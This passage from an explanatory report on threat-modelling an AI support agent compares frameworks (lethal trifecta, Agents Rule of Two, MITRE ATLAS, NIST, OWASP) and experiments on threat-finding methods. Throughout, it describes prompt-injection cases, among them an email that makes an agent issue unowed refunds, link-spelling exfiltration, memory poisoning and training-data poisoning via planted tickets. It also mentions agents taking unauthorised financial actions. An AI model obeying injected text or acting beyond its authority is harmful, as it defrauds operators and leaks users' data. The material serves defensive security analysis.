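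The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged a few months later in *New prompt injection papers*. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads a claim containing hidden instructions and pays the attacker €4,800. In another example, the instructions make the agent look up every previous claim separately and retry after each failure, which increases the insurer's bill and blocks legitimate claims. Blue41 sells monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in finding the trifecta incomplete, but the email refund supports its point. If the shop blocked every outgoing reply, its agent would no longer have all three properties but would still pay the refund.

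Blue41 recommends looking for any route from untrusted input to an action with real consequences, which amounts to forward tracing. It reports that Microsoft now offers agent software that blocks consequential tools while untrusted content is in scope. Applying this rule strictly in the shop would block every refund, because every conversation begins with a customer's email.

### The Agents Rule of Two

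Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and adds changes to a system as well as communication. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

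A new session starts with an empty context window, the text that the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

The shop's agent has all three here too. Removing A would mean accepting email only from trusted senders, which would not work for customer support. Without B, the agent could not look up orders, but it could still answer general questions from the help articles, which might be enough for some of the shop's email. To restrict C, the shop could let the agent look up orders but have it draft replies and refunds for staff to approve.

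Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This does not help with refunds, because the agent has to change the order database after reading the customer's email.

Approval by staff works only if they review requests carefully, and Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a request. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers, according to Willison. During each session with a coding agent, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of participants refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support its own automated alternative, which it said would have blocked 89 per cent. Support staff reviewing refunds might do better than developers reviewing commands, but the result is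 a reason to send them only unusual refunds, so that they don't spend all day approving routine ones.

Willison praised Meta's rule but objected that its diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those inside a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

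Under Ayzenberg's reply, whether an agent satisfies the rule depends on which systems the analyst considers sensitive. Suppose the shop removes the agent's access to orders and lets it answer general questions on its own. The mail gateway still files the agent's replies in the ticket archive, where they are used to train the next set of weights. An analyst who regards the archive as a harmless record would conclude that the agent satisfies the rule.

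Meta's rule also applies to one session at a time, whereas an attack using planted tickets takes at least two, weeks apart. The fine-tuning job that runs between those sessions has all three properties the rule covers, since it processes customers' text, can access the model registry and changes the weights. The job is not an agent, so a team would probably never apply the rule to it. If they did, they would have someone review the tickets, or test the new weights before the model server loads them.

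Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Staff approval might still catch some of the mass refunds. Neither rule covers the copied model or the swapped weights, because the competitor needs only ordinary replies and the person at the registry doesn't need the agent.

### Restrictions and filters in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison welcomed the approach because the limits are fixed rules that don't rely on an AI system's judgement.

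But fixed rules can have gaps. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had a web tool that could open only addresses from the user, from search results or from links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it had opened.

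Anthropic has also reported progress in stopping the injections themselves. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its coding agent in "auto mode", where software decides which actions to allow. That is a strong result, but even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent would still produce no successes one time in twenty. The test also used 72 prepared scenarios, and an attacker can write new ones. Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

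Later in August, Willison (2026) discussed a case in which auto mode allowed an agent to start a malicious program and then, in a few runs, blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He agreed with the advice to run agents in a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic. A sandbox would do little to protect the shop's refunds, because the agent needs access to the real order database to issue them.

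## Published catalogues of attacks and how they are sorted

An analyst will find the planted tickets only if they know that fine-tuning on a stranger's text can change a model. Published catalogues of attacks supply such knowledge. Each catalogue sorts attacks differently, which affects where an analyst looks for the email refund and what advice they find there.

### What the attacker influences and wants

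Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, produced one of the earliest taxonomies. They had systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind, and asked three questions about an attack:

- **Influence:** does the attacker alter the training data (causative), or only probe and exploit a model that is already trained (exploratory)?
- **Specificity:** does the attacker care about particular inputs (targeted) or about any they can find (indiscriminate)?
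- **Security violation:** does something harmful get through (integrity), or does the system make so many mistakes that nobody can use it (availability)?

Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight classes. The planted tickets are a causative, targeted attack on integrity, and the email refund is an exploratory one. The first question is useful because it separates attacks on the shop's monthly training from attacks on its daily replies, and the shop needs to protect both. But the email refund ends up in the same class as a spam message that gets past a filter. A filter's mistake is only a wrong label, whereas the shop's system can act on its answer by moving money, and none of the three questions covers that difference. The copied model fits none of the eight classes, since it harms neither integrity nor availability. The same research group later added privacy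 as a third kind of violation.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, is organised in a similar way. The 2025 edition first separates predictive AI, which labels or forecasts, from generative AI. Within each, it groups attacks by the attacker's objective: to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Generative AI has a fourth objective, misuse, or getting a model to produce output that its owner's restrictions should prevent. The taxonomy also covers what the attacker controls, such as the training data or the documents a model reads.

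For the email refund, the analyst looks under generative AI and must choose between two attacks. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf. The shop's customer could count as either, as a user because they write to the agent, or as a third party because the agent works for the shop and reads the email on its behalf. The analyst should read both entries. The entry on indirect injection has more useful advice for the shop, which is to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and design the system with that in mind, for example by giving fewer permissions to models that read untrusted text.

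Sorting by objective has drawbacks here. "Integrity violation" covers a refund, a rude reply and a wrong delivery date, while an email that steals both records and money belongs under two objectives. An analyst who stops at the objective will not have recorded which data store the attack changes or how much the shop could lose.

NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), in November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft still sorts attacks by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the type of machine learning and the stage of the life cycle. The NIST (2026) bulletin announcing the draft says it focuses on attacks on agents, which now have their own index. It refers to "SI systems" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

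### The stages of an attack

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, sorts its ATLAS catalogue by the attacker's aim at each stage of an attack. It calls these aims tactics and the means of achieving them techniques. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and draws the entries from real attacks and demonstrations by security teams.

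The July 2026 release of MITRE's (2026) ATLAS data file has sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance (gathering information) to impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying the system). Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from sending queries to holding the weights, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts about 101 techniques (about 170 with subdivisions) and 57 case studies in the May release. EC-Council, a training company, gives the same number of case studies and also counts 35 mitigations.

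The case studies show how an attack can combine several techniques. In one that CyberDefenders describes, Microsoft's own security testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Similarly, a competitor who copies the shop's support agent model could sell the copy or use it to test fraudulent emails without sending any to the shop. The copied model and the email refund are separate entries in the reference threats, but the first may be preparation for the second.

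ATLAS has one entry for prompt injection in general and another for indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *Indirect* gives websites and databases as possible sources of the injected text. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, lists the general entry under the tactic "execution". MITRE defines that tactic as running malicious code, although the shop's email contains only English sentences. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* also describes such prompts as a way to gain initial access, which is a different tactic. An analyst who reads only one column of the matrix could easily miss the entry.

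The email refund spans several columns of the ATLAS matrix. The customer injects instructions, the agent uses a tool on the customer's behalf, and the shop suffers financial harm, which ATLAS lists under "impact". Like a branch of an attack tree, this sequence shows that the shop can also intervene after the injection. But much of the matrix describes an intruder who moves through a network, steals passwords and avoids detection. The customer does none of that and needs only one email and a few seconds. The matrix suits the swapped weights better, since whoever replaces the file probably has to obtain a password and reach the registry first.

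The indirect entry comes with little advice. PromptRiskDB lists two mitigations, one of them logging, which can help the shop identify a malicious email but does not stop the refund. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, has no artifacts defined for the entry yet. In a relevant case study from February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the OpenClaw agent silently run a malicious script. The shop's agent can't run scripts, so the shop has to work out the equivalent harm for itself.

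### Lists of causes and effects

OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, last revised for 2025, does not classify its entries by a single criterion. Prompt injection, the first entry, is a method of attack. "Excessive agency", the sixth, is a weakness in how a team built the system. "Sensitive information disclosure" and "misinformation" are effects. This mixture does little harm in a list meant to make developers aware of common problems. In a threat model, however, one event can match separate entries for its cause, the weakness involved and its effect, each with its own page of advice.

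The email refund matches at least two of these entries. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers injected text that people can't see but the model can read. A developer who reads only that entry will concentrate on the email and the model, perhaps by filtering invisible characters. The entry on excessive agency covers the agent's tools, permissions and freedom to act without approval. It would lead the developer to the check on refunds, which blocked five of the six routes in the shop's attack tree, but a hurried reader might not connect this entry with a malicious email.

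OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, is closer to the shop's situation. The email refund fits "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do, and "tool misuse and exploitation", in which the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully. Here too, describing the refund takes one entry for what happens to the agent and another for what the agent then does, so a team that assigns the ten entries to ten people should make sure that the people responsible for these two talk to each other.

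Microsoft's early guidance includes a 2019 taxonomy that sorts risks by type of failure, which lets it cover problems without an attacker. It lists eleven intentional failures, all attacks, and six unintentional ones, including incomplete testing and "side effects", where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The taxonomy predates today's language model agents, and the intentional failure closest to the email refund is the perturbation attack.

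In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a second taxonomy for agents. It sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents or already known from other AI systems. The email refund is a known security failure called cross-domain prompt injection, so an analyst who expected to need only the new failures would skip it. The distinction helps researchers decide what to study, but a known failure can cost the shop just as much as a new one.

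The same publication includes a test on an email assistant with a memory. An attacker's email got the assistant to remember an instruction to forward certain messages. The attack worked in 40 per cent of trials, and in more than 80 per cent after the testers told the assistant to check its memory before replying. The shop's agent has no such memory, but its ticket archive does a similar job more slowly through the monthly fine-tuning, so the entry on memory poisoning is still worth reading.

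### Several hundred refunds and no attacker

The accidental mass refunds do not fit in ATLAS, because MITRE words each of its sixteen tactics as something an adversary is trying to do. Barreno's taxonomy and the NIST taxonomy also start with an attacker. That limit is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a shop that built its threat model from any of the three would leave out these expensive refunds.

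OWASP's entry on excessive agency, which helps with the email refund, also covers the accident. It concerns damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected or manipulated output, whatever the cause, and it lists poor model performance as one possible cause. Microsoft's agent taxonomy includes hallucination and misinterpreted instructions among its known safety failures, and either could describe an agent that misreads a help article. These entries describe the model's mistake, but the analyst still has to add that the mistake repeats across hundreds of orders before anyone notices.

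In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling "SI control incidents". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these are significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the operator's policies or controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. An action that an attacker caused through prompt injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

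The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks, but the mass refunds probably qualify because the shop has at least an implicit policy of refunding only what it owes. The email refund doesn't qualify. When the shop discovers several hundred strange refunds, it won't yet know which kind they are, so it should be able to suspend the agent's refunds before it knows the cause.

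NIST may keep the same division in its general guidance on incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Using a catalogue on the shop

The shop's diagram has 28 elements and ATLAS has about 170 techniques and subdivisions, which makes 4,760 possible pairs. Nobody should work through them all. It is also a mistake to go down a list of ten and write "addressed" beside each entry, because the result describes the list and could be attached to any system. An analyst can avoid both problems in three steps, preferably after drawing the diagram and looking for threats without help:

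1. **Select by architecture.** Write down what the system does, then keep the entries that apply to such a system. The shop's agent reads strangers' text, retrieves articles, uses tools and runs a supplier's model that the shop fine-tunes on its own tickets. The ATLAS data file helps by labelling techniques as relevant to predictive, generative or agentic AI, or to an enterprise generally.
2. **Attach each entry to a component and an outcome.** "Prompt injection" becomes a threat to the shop when the analyst writes that a customer's email makes the agent program record a refund the shop does not owe. If nobody can complete the sentence, either the entry does not apply or the diagram is missing something.
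3. **Record why an entry was rejected,** and what change to the system would make it relevant again.

A few rows from the shop's record might look like this:

| Entry | Decision | Component | Outcome, or reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (ATLAS) | Keep | Agent program | A customer receives a refund the shop does not owe |
| Data and model poisoning (OWASP) | Keep | Ticket archive, fine-tuning job | A planted phrase obtains generous refunds |
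| Membership inference (NIST) | Keep | Model server | Someone learns that a particular customer's complaint was in the training data |
| Insecure communication between agents (OWASP) | Reject | None | The shop has one agent. Reconsider if it adds another |
| Avoiding AI security software (ATLAS) | Undecided | Mail gateway | The diagram does not show whether the gateway uses a learned spam filter |

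The last row gives the analyst a question to ask the engineers about the system, which may be more useful than the entry itself. The fourth row saves a new colleague from wondering next year whether anyone had considered the problem. The reason for a rejection should be one a reviewer can check. "Unlikely" is too vague for that, but a reviewer can compare "one agent" with the diagram and see that it no longer holds once a second agent is added.

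The catalogues don't cover details specific to the shop, such as the fact that customers can write delivery notes or that the ticket archive keeps the agent's own replies. An analyst who notices something on the diagram that isn't in any catalogue should still keep it in the threat model.

### New attacks and other people's systems

Catalogues lag behind attackers. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, but ATLAS had no entry for it until October 2023. A team that relied on the catalogue during that time would have released a support agent without considering prompt injection, the first reference threat. The delay is partly deliberate, because an entry needs evidence and a catalogue that included every rumour would be less useful to a small team.

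MITRE has responded by publishing faster. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases, and that a recent project with sixteen companies contributed more than 45 techniques and subdivisions and more than 20 case studies. The project also helped produce the first of a series of rapid reports on new incidents. The figures for 2021 below come from MITRE (2021), those for 2025 from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and those for 2026 from CyberDefenders.

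| Release | Techniques | Subdivisions | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | About 101 | About 69 | 57 |

ATLAS added about as many techniques in the last eight months as in the four years before. Some of the growth comes from new attacks on agents and some from more people writing entries, but the totals don't show how much comes from each. A larger catalogue is also more work to use, so MITRE added a filter for how much evidence supports a technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that an attacker has used it. PromptRiskDB's copy of the catalogue rates prompt injection as realized but indirect prompt injection only as demonstrated. The lower rating is little reassurance for the shop, because anyone with an email address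 can attempt the attack.

Faster releases do not remove the lag. NIST seems to accept this for AI security in general. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating.

A second complaint is that catalogues describe classes of attack, whereas an attacker faces a particular system and can combine classes. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, make this case for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In one example, a weather service returns text containing a malicious payload, and a second tool then writes it to disk. Both tools are legitimate, but using one after the other causes harm. Shen and colleagues find the OWASP lists too abstract to deal with such chains. They also argue that STRIDE and ATLAS describe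 concrete system actions, such as opening a file, and do not natively cover attacks on a model's reasoning. This last criticism applies better to STRIDE than to ATLAS, which has had an entry for manipulating a model with text since 2023. Shen and colleagues are also presenting a rival product, built on a list of 38 threats to this protocol, and a more specific list will still go out of date.

Chains of attacks can also cross from software into hardware. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe how a prompt injection could trigger a bug that makes a software library repeatedly read the memory next to the model's weights until some of the stored bits flip. The altered weights then make the model give wrong answers. Banerjee and colleagues arrange attacks in columns like those of ATT&CK and also sort them by the attacker's access, which ranges from remote use of the software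 to physical possession of the machine. An analyst can then discard attacks that need more access than anyone plausibly has, and can also see when a weak attacker might gain stronger access by combining two attacks.

MITRE's case studies address part of this complaint, because each describes an attack on a real or realistic system step by step. They are most helpful when the system resembles the reader's own. CyberDefenders includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay among its examples. In 2016, Tay learned from conversations with the public until users taught it to be abusive, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The shop also trains on what strangers write, so the case is a good argument for reviewing tickets before fine-tuning. But Tay's users acted openly and the damage was obvious at once. A planted phrase might have no effect for months, so the shop could not count on noticing it as quickly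 as Microsoft did.

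## What experiments show about what each method finds

The arguments for one layout over another rest mostly on worked examples. A few research groups have also run experiments in which they train participants in a method, give them a system description and count the threats the participants report.

To mark the reports, the researchers draw up an answer key. A reported threat that they accept is a true positive (TP), one that they reject is a false positive (FP), and a threat on the key that the team overlooked is a false negative (FN). From these counts they calculate up to three measures:

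- Productivity = TP ÷ hours worked
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Suppose the key for the shop consists of the five reference threats. A team works for two hours and reports four threats, three of which are on the key. Its productivity is 1.5 correct threats per hour, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. If the reported threat that isn't on the key is real and the researchers didn't think of it, the measured precision is too low. If the team and the researchers overlooked a sixth threat, the measured recall is too high.

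Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how much effort STRIDE takes and how effective it is. They say nobody had done this empirically, although STRIDE had been in use for more than a decade. They studied 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, summarise the result as higher precision and recall with lower productivity, but do not say what they are comparing it with. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, cite the same study as evidence that analysts often overlook threats even when they aim for full coverage, which makes the recall sound less impressive. The study tested no other method, so it cannot show whether the students would have found more threats with, say, an attack tree.

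### The two variants of STRIDE

In 2018, Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction in an experiment with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* repeated the comparison in 2022 with 45 master's students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. Both experiments used a home monitoring system that alerts the owner to events such as smoke.

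In the replication, twelve teams used the element variant and ten used the interaction variant. Each team drew its own data flow diagram, looked for threats and entered them in a template. The averages per team from both experiments were:

| | 2018, element | 2018, interaction | 2022, element | 2022, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
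| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in productivity or precision. The element variant was slightly ahead in 2018 and the interaction variant in 2022, which is consistent with chance. The higher totals in 2018 probably reflect larger teams and more time. Shostack recommends the element variant to beginners, but most of the 2022 students were new to this kind of work, and they did no worse with the interaction variant and liked it more.

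The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the variants are equally good. The replication tested for equivalence separately, defining it as a difference of no more than half a correct threat per hour and five percentage points of precision. The data did not establish equivalence on either measure. The paper concludes that the variants are "not equivalent", but a failed equivalence test leaves the question open. A clear answer would have been hard to get from 22 teams that differed so much from one another.

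The number of correct threats per team ranged from zero to ten under both variants. One team using the element variant reported 70 threats, of which the researchers rejected 63. They marked a threat as incorrect if a team left out its description or assumptions, and this team had mostly listed categories. Excluding this team lowers the average number of incorrect threats for the element variant from 11.3 to 6.5.

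It is unclear whether either variant leads people to overlook fewer threats. The replication did not measure recall, and Tuma is an author of two conflicting accounts of the 2018 experiment. The replication reports that the experiment found a significant difference in recall, whereas Tuma and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it found none.

Under both variants, the students found few threats of repudiation or elevation of privilege, about two per team. This matters for the shop because elevation of privilege is the STRIDE category that best fits the email refund. Experts may find more of these threats. According to Tuma and Mbaka, earlier experiments suggest that experts spread their attention more evenly across the categories, while non-experts report a lot of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

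### Cards, invented attackers and attack trees

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared STRIDE with two methods that start from the attacker. More than 250 people took part in 2015 and 2016, from novices to professionals. Mead, in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, describes the study, which covered:

- **STRIDE**, in a lightweight version from Ford.
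- **Security Cards**, a deck from the University of Washington that prompts a group to brainstorm about an attacker's motives, resources and methods.
- **Persona non Grata**, from DePaul University, in which analysts invent an attacker in some detail and work out what that person would do.

Mead's example persona is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment and then failed to get a job with the local authority. He steals a control computer and radio equipment and makes the pumping stations release sewage. She based him on a man convicted of doing this in Queensland in 2000. The shop could invent an engineer at a rival firm who needs a support model but has no budget to train one. This persona would lead the analyst to the copied model.

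Each team applied one method to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to a second system. The systems were an aircraft maintenance application and a drone. Having the same people use two methods reduces the effect of differences between teams, although practice with the first method may help with the second.

Teams using STRIDE varied greatly in what they reported. Security Cards uncovered the most types of threat, but results also varied substantially between teams. Persona non Grata produced the narrowest and most consistent results. None of the three led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never found certain types of threat. Mead gives these results without rates, so the size of the differences is unclear.

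The answer key for the student teams was a set of threat types that professionals had identified. Some methods led students to many types outside this set, and Mead says these may have been mistakes or "just unusual". This matters when judging Security Cards, which are meant to encourage unusual ideas and so will produce some that the experts did not have.

The SEI team expected combining the cards with the personas to give more complete and consistent results, and designed a hybrid method that also uses parts of STRIDE. It tried the hybrid on a medium-sized real project but could not draw general conclusions from that one case.

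A few experiments have tested attack trees. In 2009, Opdahl and Sindre had students compare them with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, report that the students performed better with attack trees. In a later experiment by Karpati and others, industry practitioners also found more threats with attack trees, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both methods start from the attacker, so these experiments do not show whether working back from a goal finds more threats than going through a diagram component by component.

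A favourable result may also fail to replicate. Labunets and colleagues found that a visual method of risk assessment was better than a textual one for identifying threats. In a replication, also with students, the two methods produced threats and security controls of statistically equivalent quality.

### Setting priorities before looking for threats

Tuma and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, which differ in when analysts decide which threats matter. In ordinary STRIDE, analysts list threats first and rank them afterwards. In eSTRIDE, they first mark assets on the diagram and decide how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matters. They then follow the important assets through the system and consider only threats to the high-priority properties. In the shop, analysts using eSTRIDE might start with the integrity of the order database and trace every route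 to a refund, but skip the confidentiality of help articles that anyone can read.

Seven industry experts analysed an app for installing software updates on a vehicle. Three used STRIDE and four used eSTRIDE. After three hours of training, each team had up to six hours for the diagram and the analysis.

| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
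| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total correct | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 | — |

The team that set priorities first found twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, including all four that the STRIDE team found. It did not find them sooner, because it spent most of the first day on the diagram. The STRIDE team found more medium and low-priority threats, and slightly more correct threats per hour (3 against 2.6).

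Recordings of the sessions suggest a reason for the difference. The eSTRIDE team discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible, while the STRIDE team worked quickly and finished about an hour early. For one threat, the STRIDE team wrote "The phone can be hacked" without explaining how, while the eSTRIDE team described what data an attacker could collect and how they could use it.

Both teams had a precision of 1 only because the researchers left the 15 vague threats out of the calculation. If they had counted these as incorrect, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 12 ÷ 27, or 0.44. The student replication counted threats without a description as incorrect, so its precision figures are not comparable with these.

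With only two teams, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. The eSTRIDE team might have found more under either method because its members worked well together, had a better domain expert or had a fourth member. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge the influence of team dynamics. They also note that the fourth member was a trainee, that the researchers helped choose the teams, and that some of the researchers had designed eSTRIDE.

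Student teams using the same method can find very different numbers of threats. Twelve teams used the same element variant in the 2022 replication, and in 30 of the 66 possible pairings of these teams, one team found at least four more correct threats than the other. Teams of two students may vary more than experienced engineers, and these counts cover threats of every priority. Even so, two teams could easily differ by four high-priority threats without any difference in method. An experiment would need many teams for each method to rule this out.

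The case study gives better support to having two teams look at the same system. Together the teams found 19 different correct threats, but neither found more than 13, so an organisation that relied on either team alone would have missed about a third of them. Some of this gain may come from more people spending more hours on the task, and the study cannot show whether giving the teams different methods also helps.

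### Payments made by AI agents

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) compares two lists of threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced so that AI shopping agents can pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on signed records, called mandates, of what the user has authorised. The signature protects a mandate from later changes, but not the information the agent used to prepare it.

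In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A weakened check inside the agent lets this through. The user sees no warning and approves the higher limit. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO, the seven-layer framework for agents, to build a catalogue of 48 threats. They considered five ways to deploy the protocol, including one where the shopping agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server. For comparison, they used STRIDE-GPT, a program that has a language model carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each deployment and got 124 threat scenarios.

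A second language model then compared each catalogue entry with all 124 scenarios. An entry counted as fully covered if one or more scenarios described the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and the relevant deployment conditions. It counted as partly covered if they described the main failure and its effect but omitted or generalised a protocol detail.

| Family of threats | Example | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Total |
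|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated meaning | Catalogue text changes what the agent asks the user to sign | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| False authority | Someone signs with a stolen key | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and sources of trust | The agent connects to an impostor's server | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Transaction state | Someone reuses an old authorisation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | A marketplace hides which seller was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
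| Total | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly. It did best on false authority, with 8 of 9, and worst on accountability, with 3 of 7. The false authority result is unsurprising, since spoofing is one of STRIDE's six categories. Repudiation is another, so the low accountability score is more surprising. It is possibly low because several accountability threats concern evidence that nobody recorded or kept, and a missing record does not appear on a diagram. However, the family has only seven threats, so one more match would have raised the share from 43 to 57 per cent.

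These results do not show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because the lists differ in who made them as well as in the method. Researchers who had studied the protocol closely built the MAESTRO catalogue, while a language model produced the STRIDE list in five runs. Experts using STRIDE might have found most of the missing threats, and a language model using MAESTRO might have missed many of the 48. Separating the two effects would require testing both methods with experts and with a language model.

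The MAESTRO catalogue was also the answer key, so it scored 48 out of 48 by definition. STRIDE-GPT could have gone beyond it only by producing a scenario that matched nothing in the catalogue, and all 124 of its scenarios matched at least one entry. Partial matches counted, however, so a broad scenario could match an entry without containing the same detail. This weakens the evidence that the catalogue is complete because STRIDE-GPT added no threats to it. A fairer answer key would combine valid threats from both lists with threats from a third group that had seen neither.

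The marking has weaknesses too. The researchers checked the 32 proposed matches by hand and changed one from full to partial, but they did not check the 16 entries that the language model judged uncovered. Two outside specialists confirmed that these 16 were valid threats and did not duplicate matched entries, but this does not establish that every STRIDE-GPT scenario missed them, so the number of missed threats could be lower than 16. However, the STRIDE-GPT runs used the same description of the protocol's stages and security properties as the catalogue, which Aviv and colleagues say may have increased the agreement.

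They also point out that one run per deployment cannot show how much the results vary. A rerun with the same model might cover 28 threats or 36. The comparison also counts every threat equally, so the totals do not show whether the 16 missed threats include any of the eight the researchers rated high-risk.

The study is still informative about automation, because a few runs of a freely available program recovered two-thirds of an expert catalogue at least roughly, and 40 per cent of it in full. A team could use such a list as a first draft, though it would probably lack details specific to the system. Aviv and colleagues considered comparing their catalogue with ASTRIDE but could not find the public materials needed to reproduce its analysis.

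### Language models as analysts and reviewers

THREATFOREST, the Amazon program that drafts attack trees from source code, divides the work among several language model agents. Leo and colleagues tested whether this helps by also giving the whole task to the same model in a single request. The full program covered more threats and structured its output more uniformly, but the individual items from the single request were as good or better.

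The single request was much better than the full program at linking attack steps to techniques in catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK. A panel of language models judged 63 per cent of the single request's links defensible, compared with 29 per cent of the full program's, which came from a separate text-matching model. A wrong link can lead an engineer to advice about a different attack, so an analyst should check the links before using the mitigations attached to them.

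The language models on the panel mostly agreed with one another, but that does not show that a security engineer would agree with them. Leo and colleagues note that such judges tend to be lenient and favour their own output, and they tried to counter this by adding a model that could only lower the scores. They also describe work by Bhatia and others on threats to real cloud systems, in which language models' performance varied substantially with how the researchers prompted them, which is another reason not to judge a method by a single run.

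Mbaka and Tuma tested language models as advisers to people who check a list of threats. In a pilot study, 41 master's students were shown ten realistic threats and ten bogus ones and had to pick out the realistic ones. The threats were divided between a code repository on GitHub and a deployment on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Some students had a data flow diagram, some could consult GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had both and some had neither. The last column below is calculated from the other two, by adding the realistic threats accepted to the bogus threats rejected.

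| Help available | Realistic threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the language model accepted more realistic threats but also more bogus ones. Those with only the model made barely more correct decisions than those with no help, and those with both aids did little better than chance. All the students with the model accepted its first answer. Most knew little about security, so they may not have been able to tell when it was wrong.

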